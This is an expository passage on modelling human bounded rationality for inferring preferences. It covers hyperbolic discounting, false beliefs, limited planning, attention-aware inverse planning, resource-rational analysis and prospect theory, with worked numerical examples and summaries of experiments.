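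Some behaviour suggests that people foresee temptation. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) gives the example of paying a personal trainer to force you out of bed at six in the morning. Someone who could rely on following her own plans would have no reason to pay for this. In the donut example, closing the shop would let the Sophisticated agent take the shorter route, raising the value of her best plan from 2.33 to 2.8. She would therefore give up to 0.47 to have the shop closed, whereas the Naive agent would give nothing, because she already expects to walk past it.

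Paying for commitment also helps rule out another explanation for the same curve. A perfectly patient woman could produce it if she had to guess how much she would enjoy each outcome, and the noise variance of her guesses grew in proportion to the delay. If she initially expects outcomes to be worth 0 on average, by Bayes' rule she should multiply each guess by 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay and k is the noise variance added per step of delay divided by the variance of her initial expectations. On average, her estimates match a hyperbolic discounter's, and their order reverses in the same way. But she would not pay to bind herself, because her later judgement will be better informed.

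### The agent as a short program

Evans and colleagues wrote these agents in WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic models. The version without uncertain beliefs takes about twenty lines. In outline, it consists of two functions that call each other:

```
choose(state, delay):
    give each action the weight exp(α × value(state, action, delay))
    pick one action with probability proportional to its weight

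value(state, action, delay):
    if the walk is over, the value is 0
    now  = utility(state, action) / (1 + k × delay)
    next = the state this action leads to
    plan = choose(next, delay + 1)
    the value is now + the average of value(next, plan, delay + 1)
```

This is the Naive agent. To make her Sophisticated, a programmer only has to replace "delay + 1" with "0" in the line that begins with "plan". Once the program exists, specifying which of the two types someone is adds one bit to the description, and specifying the strength of her impatience adds a few more. The same program works for any map and any set of restaurants. A programmer can add other biases in the same way, including limits on how far ahead people look.

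### Adding false beliefs

So far the woman has known exactly which restaurants are open. To relax this, Evans and colleagues replace the true state of the world with her probability for each possible state, p(s). She averages expected utility over those states, and revises her probabilities when she observes something, o:

p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)

Suppose the agent is 80% confident that a noodle shop is open. From across the street she sees that its windows are dark. They are dark on 10% of the evenings when the shop is open and 90% of the evenings when it is closed, so her confidence drops to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. She also allows for what she may learn later on the walk, so she may go and look at a shop that is probably closed if it is close enough to the café.

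False beliefs can also explain a detour. In one of Evans and colleagues' maps, the longer route to the café leads past a noodle shop. Someone who takes it may be avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles, thought the shop was open, and settled for the café when she found it closed.

### What an observer infers from a donut

An observer can use the woman's choices and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each combination of her beliefs p(s), utilities U, type Y (no discounting, Naive or Sophisticated), discount parameter k and noise parameter α. The same method gave the probability of each goal in the maze experiment.

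Evans and colleagues start by assuming that every value in a fixed range is equally likely, and they treat the five components as independent. They divide the continuous quantities into a grid and calculate the probability of every combination.

Adding this to the model changes what an observer infers when the woman stops at the donut shop. Suppose he knows that she values one of the two meals at 14 and the other at 6, but not which, and thinks both possibilities equally likely. He also assumes that α is 1 and treats the moment at the door as a simple choice between the two meals. If he thinks she plans optimally and doesn't discount, he expects a woman who prefers the café to stop for a donut only about once in 3,000 walks. He therefore wrongly becomes 99.97% confident that she prefers donuts.

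If he instead assumes that she is Naive with a k of 1, he expects her to stop about 79% of the time if she prefers the café and almost always if she prefers donuts. Seeing her stop then raises his confidence that she prefers donuts from 50% to only 56%.

The first observer's mistake matters when circumstances change. Suppose he orders lunch for her a day ahead, and either meal would arrive at noon. The delay is the same for both, so she would choose the café, but he orders donuts. He could keep believing that she prefers the café if he assumed her choices were noisier. For example, with an α of 0.1, a woman who prefers the café would stop for donuts 31% of the time, but he would then have to expect her other choices to be nearly as erratic.

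Allowing for temptation does not give a unique answer either. If the café is worth 14, the Naive agent stops at the shop only if k is above about 0.67, and if it is worth 20, only if k is above about 1.17. Evans and colleagues therefore report how the probabilities of different properties depend on one another. In the noodle shop example, if the woman was confident that the shop was open, she probably likes noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, her walk is no evidence of how much she likes them.

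Systematic mistakes can make preferences easier to infer. If a woman who never feels tempted walks straight to the café, an observer learns only that she prefers it to the donut. If the observer knows that a woman is Sophisticated, with a k of 1 and a utility of 6 for donuts, her detour also shows that the café is worth between 12 and 18 to her. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) describes a study in which models that treated people as merely noisy did significantly worse than models with systematic biases. In that study, a correctly modelled irrational agent could also reveal more about its goals than a rational one.

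### Do people explain choices the same way?

Evans and colleagues ran three experiments to see whether people make similar inferences. The map had two donut shops. In one walk, the agent headed for the vegetarian café but turned off near the end and ate at the second donut shop, although the first was slightly closer to where he started. In the other, he took a longer route to the café that avoided the second shop. The Naive model predicts the first walk and the Sophisticated model predicts the second.

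In the first experiment, 120 people in two groups rated explanations of these walks from 1 to 3. They knew the agent had accurate information, and they had already seen two walks suggesting that he preferred the café. The highest-rated explanation was that he gave in to temptation in the first walk and avoided it in the second. People found it less plausible that he wanted variety, a long walk or simply a donut. However, the researchers supplied the explanations, choosing four that people in a pilot study had often written themselves.

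In the second experiment, participants had seen no earlier walks, and nobody told them what the agent knew. One group of 31 people explained the first walk in their own words, and another group of 40 explained the second. The researchers sorted the answers into categories that matched properties in the model. For example, "he did not know about the closer donut shop" corresponded to the agent giving that shop less than a 15% probability of being open. For both walks, the top three explanations were the same for people and the model.

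This time, temptation ranked below false beliefs and ordinary preferences as an explanation, both in people's judgements and in the model. In the model, temptation produces these walks only when the utilities fall within a narrow range. Most Naive agents would have done something else, so Bayes' rule assigns temptation a lower probability.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the same agent on three walks. He ate at a donut shop twice and at the café once, and on the café walk he took the long route. Even though he ate there less often, 54% of the participants thought he preferred the café, and the model gave this preference a probability of 59%. A Sophisticated agent can prefer the café and still eat more donuts, because from some starting points every reasonable route passes a donut shop. The model without temptation assigned him a preference for donuts and treated the café walk as noise.

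This third result is weaker than it looks. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the true share could be below half. The usual margin for 50 separate yes-or-no answers would be larger, about 14 points. The two percentages also measure different things. If every participant had been 59% confident that the agent preferred the café, all of them should have chosen it. The experiment does show that many people do not treat the most frequent choice as the preferred one.

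### What agreement with human judges is worth

These experiments directly test the model as an account of how people explain one another's behaviour. They provide much less evidence about whether the model can infer what someone actually wants, because the agents, like the dots in Baker and colleagues' mazes, had no preferences to check the inferences against. Evans and colleagues assume that people judge preferences well in simple, everyday situations, and they list finding a better standard than these judgments as a priority for further work.

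The assumption is plausible for a walk past a donut shop, but it can fail in a way that such experiments would not detect. If people tend to blame temptation when the real cause is ignorance, a model that matched their judgements perfectly would make the same mistake.

Researchers still use this test. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), participants estimated how much two people would like a food, before and after seeing what those people did. Seeing them eat the food raised the estimates, especially when it had taken effort to get. An inverse planning model predicted the changes with a correlation of 0.991, close to the maximum of 0.997 set by how well the participants agreed with one another. Testing whether the participants' judgements are correct requires evidence about people whose preferences the researchers know in some other way.

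### Where false beliefs come from

Evans and colleagues' model does not explain where its agents' false beliefs came from, but several later models do. *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision* (Papadamos, 2023) formalises confirmation bias, framing bias and anchoring bias as ways of updating beliefs, and examines whether someone who updates in these ways can still reach the truth.

In *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, Compte (2023) shows how limited attention can mislead someone who reasons correctly about everything she notices. His agents compare two theories and ignore weak evidence because processing information takes effort. Suppose a man wonders whether his dreams foretell the future. He expects a striking coincidence on 10% of days if they do and on 5% if they don't. Each coincidence doubles the odds that his dreams are prophetic, while each uneventful day lowers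 those odds by about 5%.

If his dreams foretell nothing, he will see about five coincidences in 100 days. Starting from even odds, he should end up at about five to one against prophecy if he uses all the evidence, but he ends up at 32 to one in favour if he ignores the uneventful days. A more sophisticated agent in Compte's model also ignores weak evidence, but she knows this and allows for it. As with temptation, the result depends on whether people understand their own limitation.

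People can also be wrong about what their actions will do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people plan almost optimally for a world that works as they imagine it. For example, a driver who skids on ice may have steered sensibly for a dry road. The researchers first observe people doing tasks with known goals and work out which beliefs about the controls would make their actions sensible. They then use those beliefs to infer what the same people want in new tasks.

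A single known task is not enough to infer a person's beliefs, because any action makes sense if the person believes that every button leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues use several tasks, or require the inferred beliefs to stay close to how the controls really work. They tried the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft to a landing spot. The inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's true physics did, and a program could use those beliefs to help players make the moves they intended.

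Forgetting is another source of false beliefs. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) describes an agent that reasons correctly from a faulty memory. The agent lives in a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T holds the reward, and the agent earns more by arriving sooner. At each step, the agent forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability m. Each time it acts, it works out its beliefs again from what it still remembers, so forgetting can change its beliefs about the past as well as the present.

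With perfect memory, the agent looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. At m = 0.4, it looks several times before leaving. The memory of one look has a 22% chance of lasting three steps, but after four looks there is a 62% chance that at least one memory lasts. At m = 0.7, the agent often forgets on the way and goes back to check. At m = 1, it guesses without looking. Zhu and colleagues trained each agent with its own rate of forgetting, so it behaves like a Sophisticated agent and takes precautions. A Naive agent that forgets would look once and leave confidently.

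An observer who assumed perfect memory would have to attribute the repeated looks to noise or to a fondness for the object. Zhu and colleagues ran their model backwards to estimate m. The average error fell by 90% within 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100 steps. Early evidence could be ambiguous because agents with somewhat different memories often act alike. When the true value was 0.4, the estimates stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while.

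That accuracy comes from favourable conditions. The "people" were simulated with the same model that the observer used to interpret them, and the observer knew the maze's layout, how memories fade and what the agent wanted. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their simple form of forgetting is probably not realistic enough for more complex agents. Reddy and colleagues also relied on known goals. They say that their method could in principle work without them, but that finding the correct beliefs then usually becomes too difficult.

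## How is limited planning modelled, and is it rational after all?

The tempted agents in Evans and colleagues' model plan every walk to its end, which is feasible on a small map but not in a game of chess. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a game can go about 10^24 different ways. He wanted to replace the rationality of economic theory with a kind that people have the information and computing power to use.

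### Looking for a good enough option

Simon's main simplification divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. A person examines her options one at a time and takes the first that leads to a satisfactory outcome. This became known as *satisficing*, and the boundary between the two kinds of outcome is her *aspiration level*.

In chess, a satisficing player looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position, and rejects the move if her opponent has a good reply. Simon tried this method on two positions and had to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each.

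Simon also describes a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Such a threshold can make sense even though the man would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000, because if offers arrive one at a time, he has to accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether a better offer will follow. Simon shows that a fully informed seller should accept any offer above what he can expect to get by refusing it and choosing well afterwards.

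Suppose a seller gets one offer on each of three days, any amount from $10,000 to $20,000 is equally likely, and he must sell by the third day. On the last day he has to take the offer he gets, which is $15,000 on average, so on the second day he should accept anything above $15,000. Waiting is therefore worth $16,250 on the first day, and he should accept only offers above that. With these limits he gets $16,953 on average. If he accepts anything above $15,000 on either of the first two days, he gets $16,875. The full calculation gains him only $78 and requires knowing the probabilities of all future offers. A seller without this knowledge can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

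Simon suggests that aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when such options are hard to find. A persistent person will look for new options before she lowers her aspiration level.

Satisficing also relaxes the rational-agent assumption that preferences are complete. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets all three. She never has to decide how much salary a better climate is worth, so her preferences need not be complete. An observer can therefore infer from her choice that the job met her standards, but not that she prefers it to jobs she never examined. To predict her choice, the observer also needs to know the order in which she examines the jobs, and Simon had no theory of that order. He based his proposals on everyday observation and left it to others to find out how often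 people choose this way.

### Planning a few steps ahead

Another way to limit a planner is to fix how many steps ahead she looks. With n steps of lookahead, the value of a state s is

V_n(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + E V_(n−1)(s′)], with V_0(s) = h(s)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and h(s) is a rough estimate of how good state s is, used where the lookahead ends. A chess player might base h on the pieces left on the board. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* calls a planner *myopic* if she looks only one step ahead.

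Suppose a woman is about to leave home without her keys. Going back for them has a utility of -1, and finding herself locked out ten steps later has a utility of -50. If she looks fewer than ten steps ahead, and her guess h ignores locks, she leaves without them. Extreme impatience could produce the same behaviour. Under hyperbolic discounting with a k of 10, the lockout has a discounted utility of only -50/101, or about -0.5, when she is at the door. A reminder about the lock would send her back for her keys if she hadn't looked far enough ahead, but not if she was impatient, because she would have already known about the lock.

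In a workshop paper, "Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents", Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman distinguish ignoring distant rewards from ignoring what one will learn later. Someone can count every future reward and still undervalue exploration. For example, a man in town for ten evenings knows a restaurant that is worth 5 to him each time. A new one has a 30% chance of being worth 10 each time and is otherwise worth 0. If he tries it on the first evening and then goes wherever is better, he can expect 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 45 = 61.5, compared with 50 for staying with the restaurant he knows. If he ignores what the first visit would teach him, he values the new restaurant at 3 an evening, or 30 in total, and never goes.

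A full planner stays away only if she thinks the new restaurant has less than a 9% chance of being good. An observer who assumed the man was a full planner would therefore greatly overestimate his pessimism about the restaurant, or wrongly infer that he dislikes that kind of food.

### Thinking, acting and thinking again

People rarely think to the same depth every time, and they often start acting before they have finished planning. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built this into an agent that alternates between planning and acting. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, extended it to include other mistakes. Their agent works as follows:

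1. If its current plan already covers the present situation, it carries on with the plan.
2. Otherwise, it draws a random search budget, which limits how many states it can examine. Very small and very large budgets are both unlikely.
3. It repeatedly picks a state to examine, usually one with a low estimated total cost, f = c + h, where c is the cost of getting there and h is a guess at the cost of the rest. It picks by softmax, so it sometimes follows a poor lead.
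4. When it reaches the goal or runs out of budget, it adopts the route to the last state it examined, even if that route is incomplete.
5. It follows the plan, with a small chance of a slip at each step, and returns to step 2 when the plan runs out or no longer fits the situation.

This agent can make mistakes that it cannot undo. In one puzzle that Alanqary and colleagues used, an agent walks through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent's guess h measures distance as if there were no doors, so the agent may use its only key on a door that brings it closer to the red gem and then get stuck at a second door.

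A softmax planner like the one Baker and colleagues used calculates the value of every state before it acts, so it can take a wrong step by chance but not because it overlooked the second door.

### Do observers recognise a bad plan?

Alanqary and colleagues tested whether people allow for such mistakes when they work out someone's goal. Twenty participants watched 16 animations of the gem puzzle, which paused at intervals so that they could choose the most likely gem. Some animations showed efficient routes, and others showed false steps, detours back for a key, or wasted keys that put the gem out of reach. The researchers excluded two participants and compared the other 18 with several models.

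When the agent wasted its key on the first door to the red gem, participants immediately recognised that it wanted that gem, although they could see that it would never get there. The model with limited planning made the same inference. The softmax planner's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. Across all 16 animations, the limited-planning model's estimates correlated with the participants' at 0.87.

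In a second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Alanqary and colleagues point out that exhaustive planning is implausible here, because eight blocks can be arranged in about 400,000 ways. They also modelled an agent that occasionally confuses its goal with a misspelling. When the agent stacked "paer", the 27 participants included in the analysis concluded that it meant "pear", while the softmax planner gave a higher probability to "reap", which was fewer moves away. The full model's correlation with participants' judgements was 0.86.

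The second experiment gives weaker evidence for limited planning itself. Softmax did well even on the animations with planning mistakes, probably because the agent needed only one or two moves to correct them, so they looked like random slips. In both experiments, other models did slightly better on animations that contained only slips. Observers therefore need a model of limited planning mainly when a bad plan lasts long enough to be told apart from a slip, or ruins the agent's chances.

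The full model also had more adjustable parameters than softmax, and Alanqary and colleagues chose their values to match the participants' answers as closely as possible. They checked that the model usually still performed better under other settings. People can apparently make allowances for a mistake without being able to say what kind it was. Participants noticed that something had gone wrong in 81% of the flawed gem animations and 70% of the flawed block animations, but they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

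### Measuring how far people plan

The agents in these experiments were animations, so the results show how people interpret planning rather than how far they plan themselves. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, studied people's own decisions. They treat the amount of computation as something to infer along with the goal. For each possible budget b, an observer asks what a person with that budget would do, then averages:

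P(actions | goal) = Σ P(b) × P(actions | goal, b)

A limited planning budget and random noise produce different patterns of mistakes. Suppose a chess player can win a rook in one move in one position, and by a sequence of five moves in another. A player who knows the true values but chooses with softmax noise misses both chances equally often. A player with a small budget sees the immediate win but misses the longer one nearly every time. The difficulty of the positions where someone goes wrong is therefore evidence about how far they search.

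Jacob and colleagues used the method to infer destinations from routes and what speakers meant from their words, and to predict the next move in human chess games. It matched or outperformed softmax models on all three tasks. The budgets it inferred correlated with measures of the players' skill, their partners' skill and the difficulty of the task.

The correlation with skill suggests that stronger players search more, but a strong player may instead search no further than a weak one and be better at judging the positions she reaches. Separating these explanations requires a model in which both search depth and judgement can vary. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues built one for a version of four-in-a-row on a 4 by 9 board, and reported the results in 2023. In their model, players score a position by features such as three pieces in a row, extend the most promising lines first, abandon weak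 ones and sometimes overlook a feature. They found that planning depth increased with expertise, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app. The depths are estimates from fitting this model to the players' moves, but the finding does not depend on assuming that everyone judges positions equally well.

### Planning with part of the scene

A person can also plan carefully and still go wrong because she left something out. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) model drivers who plan as if only some of the objects around them existed. Someone overtaking on a motorway has to consider the car in front and any car in the passing lane, but can ignore a car parked at the side of the road.

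The driver chooses a set of objects C to attend to. The value of attending to that set is

V(s, π_C) − |C|

The first term is how well she would actually do if she followed the best plan for a world containing only the objects in C. The second is the number of objects in C, so each object lowers the total by 1. The researchers then add a weight λ for each kind of object. A driver from North Dakota may look out for ice by habit, which gives ice a positive weight, while one from southern California may tend to ignore it. Drivers choose sets by softmax over these totals.

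In the main driving task, a driver crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 100. She loses 10 if she hits a traffic cone and 100 if she hits a parked car, which also ends the drive. On ice, the car slips to one side with a probability of 0.4. A driver with a weight of −10 for ice tends to notice a patch only if noticing it improves her expected result by more than 11 (10 for the bias and 1 for the attention). If a slip would send her into a cone, noticing the ice improves her expected result by about 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she drives across it. If half the slips would send her into a parked car, she would lose 200 in a crash, including the 100 for the missed goal. Noticing the ice then improves her expected result by about 0.2 × 200 = 40, so she avoids it. With a weight of −100, she would drive over both patches.

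Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and tried to recover the weights from 125 drives per driver. The estimates were good for ice and cones but poor for parked cars. Overlooking a parked car in the road has such serious consequences that drivers notice it at any weight in this range. A bias towards ignoring something can therefore be hard to detect when that thing is very important.

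They also asked whether standard inverse planning could explain an inattentive driver as someone with unusual preferences. They generated 100 drives by a driver who tended to overlook ice, then fitted a model of a fully attentive driver to them. The fitted driver could enjoy driving on ice between cones, discount the future and choose with varying amounts of noise. It was more erratic than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver had crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted driver crossed one and largely avoided the other. A driver who likes ice but knows it is slippery still allows for slipping, while one who hasn't noticed the ice plans for a dry road. The researchers searched for a scenario that would show this difference, so the result doesn't indicate how often standard inverse planning fails.

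In a more realistic test, the researchers placed 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, where the other cars followed the paths of real ones. They recovered each driver's weights from the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving. They already knew what the drivers wanted, which cues could attract their attention, and that each driver chose what to attend to only once, at the start. They say the method still has to be tested on human behaviour.

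### Rationality one level up

Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) contrast two ways of explaining a chess player's moves. The rules and her wish to win explain her correct moves, but her mistakes seem to require an account of the mechanism in her head, such as a limited search. Several researchers have tried to explain the mistakes in the first way too. On this view, a person makes the best use of scarce time, attention and memory, and she makes mistakes because avoiding them would use more of these resources. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call this approach *resource-rational analysis*, and Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum call it *computational rationality*.

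Suppose the best plan is worth 10, and each step of thought halves the difference in value between the current plan and the best one. The person should stop when the improvement from another step would not be worth the effort.

| Steps of thought | Value of the plan | Net value if a step costs 1 | Net value if a step costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 5.75 | 2.75 |
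| 4 | 9.38 | 5.38 | 1.38 |

She should think for three steps if each step subtracts 1 from her payoff, and for two if each subtracts 2. If the best plan were worth 100 and each step subtracted 1, she should think for six. A model with a fixed planning depth would not predict these changes. Resource rationality can therefore shorten a description of someone, because the amount each step subtracts can replace a separate planning depth for every situation.

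It also changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose checking for her keys lowers a woman's utility by 1 each morning, being locked out lowers it by 50, and she forgets her keys on 1% of mornings if she never checks. Forgetting then lowers her utility by 0.5 a morning on average, so she is right not to check, although she will regret it on the day she is locked out. If she forgets on 5% of mornings, the average loss is 2.5 and she should start checking. Whether a lockout results from a sensible habit or a foolish one therefore depends on how often she forgets.

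Simon had considered this approach and doubted it. He accepted that one could calculate how long to keep searching for options if the time and effort required were known, but he argued that people generally don't know this. Working out how much to think can also take more thought than the original problem. A person could avoid this calculation by learning from experience which shortcuts work well. Her habits should then be close to optimal where she has had plenty of practice and feedback, and less so in situations that are new to her. This makes the claim that people make the best use of their resources a prediction about particular circumstances that could be false.

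### Deriving softmax from a cost

The same idea gives softmax choice a new justification. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, describe a person with a default policy q, which is what she would do without any effort. Departing from it takes effort. She chooses her probabilities p(a) to maximise

Σ p(a) × U(a) − (1/κ) × Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a))

The first sum is her expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if she keeps to her default. A larger κ reduces the penalty for effort.

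At the maximum, she cannot gain by moving a little probability from one option to another, so the derivative must be the same for every option:

U(a) − (1/κ) × (ln(p(a)/q(a)) + 1) = m

where m is a constant. Rearranging this shows that p(a) is proportional to q(a) × exp(κ × U(a)), and since the probabilities add up to 1,

p(a) = q(a) × exp(κU(a)) / Σ q(b) × exp(κU(b))

If the default treats all options equally, q cancels out and leaves the softmax formula, with κ in the place of α.

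For options worth 1 and 0, an even default and a κ of 2, the best policy is to choose the better option 88% of the time, as in the earlier softmax example. Her expected utility is then 0.88, and subtracting 0.16 for effort leaves 0.72. Choosing the better option every time would raise her expected utility to 1, but subtracting 0.35 for effort would leave only 0.65. On this account, the best policy available to her includes some errors.

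Softmax has three interpretations. The errors may be random, they may reflect passing tastes that an observer cannot see, as in the economic version, or they may come from saving effort. All three give the same probabilities unless the default favours one option, in which case the effort account differs. This allows the default to represent a habit. For example, if the woman's default is to take the better option only 10% of the time, the formula predicts that she will take it 45% of the time, even though she prefers it.

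### Can any behaviour be called optimal?

This flexibility is also a problem. Suppose someone takes the worse of the two options 95% of the time. With a κ of 2, this behaviour is optimal if their default is to take the better one 0.7% of the time. Setting q(a) proportional to p(a) × exp(−κU(a)) makes choices optimal for any utilities and any choice probabilities above zero. An analyst who can pick the default, or the cost of each policy, after seeing the behaviour can therefore always make it optimal, but this explains nothing, and a separate default for every situation takes as long to state as the behaviour itself.

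Ordinary expected utility theory already has some of this flexibility. The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* argues that many supposed violations are compatible with it, because people may care about risk, fairness or regret. Adding a penalty for time and effort spent thinking gives defenders of rationality another way to explain results that don't seem to fit. Davis argues in *Rational representations of uncertainty* that the approach is too narrow, because researchers usually assume that people approximate the ideal solution to a problem of statistical inference, and so leave out other kinds of cognitive model. Both criticisms can be right, since a researcher who considers only optimal strategies, and is free to adjust the penalty until one of them fits, will always find one and may never try anything else.

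The best reply is to fix the costs independently of the behaviour they are supposed to explain. An experimenter can hide the rewards along several routes and charge a fee for uncovering each one, so that planning has a known price. She can also estimate a cost in one task and use it to predict behaviour in another. Zhu and colleagues' model suggests how this might work when people judge proposals, such as changes to a computer program. They assume that a person's default leans towards refusal as a proposed change gets larger, because large changes are harder to check:

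P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (ΔV − ρ × g(d))))

Here ΔV is how much the change would improve things for her, d is its size, g turns size into difficulty, and ρ is how much difficulty puts her off. One refusal could mean that she sees little value in the change or that she can't face checking it. Offering changes of different sizes with known benefits would separate these explanations. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative size for estimating ρ is one she will probably refuse. In one example, she would accept it only about 17% of the time. They tested their method in simulations, so the form of the penalty for difficulty is still an assumption about people.

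### Refuting a model of costly attention

In 2015, the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean showed that an explanation based on an unknown cost can be tested if the cost stays the same from one task to another. They consider someone who can pay attention to learn about the state of the world before she acts. The experimenter knows the true state, how likely each state was beforehand and what each outcome is worth to her, but not what attention costs her. The experimenter also records how often she takes each action in each state. Caplin and Dean proved that some cost function makes her behaviour optimal if and only if her behaviour meets two conditions.

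One condition, *no improving action switches*, requires her to make the best use of what she has learned. Suppose a screen shows mostly red or mostly blue dots, with equal probability, and she wins a prize for naming the colour correctly. If the screen is mostly red only 40% of the times she says "red", she would win more often by saying "blue" at those times. The effort that attention takes cannot justify her answer, because switching to "blue" would require no further attention.

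The other condition, *no improving attention cycles*, compares tasks. Suppose that she is right 80% of the time when the prize is worth 1, and 60% of the time when it is worth 10. Her expected winnings from one round of each are 0.8 + 6 = 6.8, but would be 0.6 + 8 = 8.6 if she swapped her levels of attention. The swap would not change her total cost, since she would use the same two levels of attention. No cost function can make her behaviour optimal in both tasks, because the extra accuracy would have to cost at most 0.2 to be worthwhile in the small task and at least 2 not to be worthwhile in the large one.

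These conditions rule out fairly little. In the dots task, they allow accuracy to rise with the prize by any amount, or to stay the same. Assuming a specific cost rules out much more. Under the cost that produces softmax with an even default, a person who is right 80% of the time for a prize of 1 must be right 94% of the time for a prize of 2. If she is right only 85% of the time for the prize of 2, that cost is wrong, but she may still be making the best use of her attention under another cost.

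A defender could explain any failure by saying that the cost changed, perhaps because she was tired during the second task. Experimenters can limit this excuse by mixing the two tasks in random order. The need to know her utilities is a more serious restriction. An experimenter who sets the prizes in a task with coloured dots can check whether someone's mistakes are worth the effort they save. An observer who watches her choose a job or a restaurant doesn't know what the outcomes are worth to her. If he can adjust her utilities as well as her costs, failing either condition no longer counts against her rationality, because he can say that she didn't want the larger prize.

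## How well do short models predict what people choose?

Researchers have tested short models of choice most thoroughly on gambles for money, because an experimenter knows every prize and probability and can check a model against thousands of choices. The best-known alternative to expected utility is *prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. Like expected utility, it multiplies a number for each outcome by a number for its probability, but it distorts both in regular ways.

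### Prospect theory

The *value function* gives a number to each gain or loss, measured from a reference point such as what the person has now:

v(x) = x^α for a gain of x, and v(−x) = −λ × x^α for a loss of x

If α is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If λ is above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which is called *loss aversion*. The *weighting function* replaces each probability p with

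w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is below 1, the model overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88, λ at 2.25, and γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

A 5% chance of winning $100 has an expected value of $5. Under prospect theory, the 5% gets a weight of 0.132 and the $100 a value of 57.5, so the gamble is worth 0.132 × 57.5 = 7.6. A certain $10 is also worth about 7.6, so the theory predicts that the person will find the gamble about as good as $10 in hand. This $10 is the gamble's *certainty equivalent*.

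| Gamble | Expected value | Certainty equivalent under prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $10 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $77 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$83 |

The same person will therefore overpay for both a lottery ticket and insurance. The value function alone could not produce this. With an α of 0.88 and undistorted probabilities, the lottery ticket would be worth only $3.32.

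Loss aversion matters when a gamble mixes gains and losses. A coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100 has an expected value of $25, but under the 1992 estimates it is worth 0.421 × 82.2 − 0.454 × 129.5, or about −24, so the model predicts that a person will refuse it. She would accept only if the prize rose to about $274. All these predictions come from four numbers, but we can't tell from those numbers whether the extra weight on a 5% chance is a preference or a mistake.

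### How much of the predictable part does a model predict?

Different people put different prices on the same gamble, so even a perfect model of the average person would make errors. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, allow for this by comparing a model with the best prediction anyone could make from the same information. They define a model's *completeness* as

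(E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best)

where each E is the average error on answers that the researchers did not use for fitting. A model that does no better than a naive rule scores 0%, and one that does as well as possible scores 100%.

They applied the measure to 8,906 certainty equivalents from 179 students in Zurich, who had priced 50 lotteries with two outcomes each. The naive rule predicted the expected value. The best possible prediction came from a lookup table of the average answer to each lottery.

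| Model | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 103.8 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.7 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.4 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.6 | 100% |

Prospect theory is still inaccurate despite its completeness of 95%. Its typical error, the square root of the figure in the table, is 8.2, compared with 10.2 for the naive rule. But the lookup table's typical error is 8.1, so a better theory of the average student could hardly improve on prospect theory.

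The 11% for expected utility is probably too low. The rule, as the 2019 paper states it, predicts a lottery's expected utility without converting that back into money. With an α of 0.88, it would price a certain $100 at $57.50. Avoiding such errors requires an α close to 1 (the fitted value was 0.98), which makes expected utility almost identical to expected value. Prospect theory has the same flaw, but the fitting procedure can still adjust its weights.

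Much of the lookup table's remaining error can also be predicted by knowing more about the individual, because some of it comes from stable differences between people. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five lotteries and fitted each group separately. For students left out of the fitting, prospect theory's error on the other 45 lotteries was 57.1 and the lookup table's was 55.5, each about ten points lower than before.

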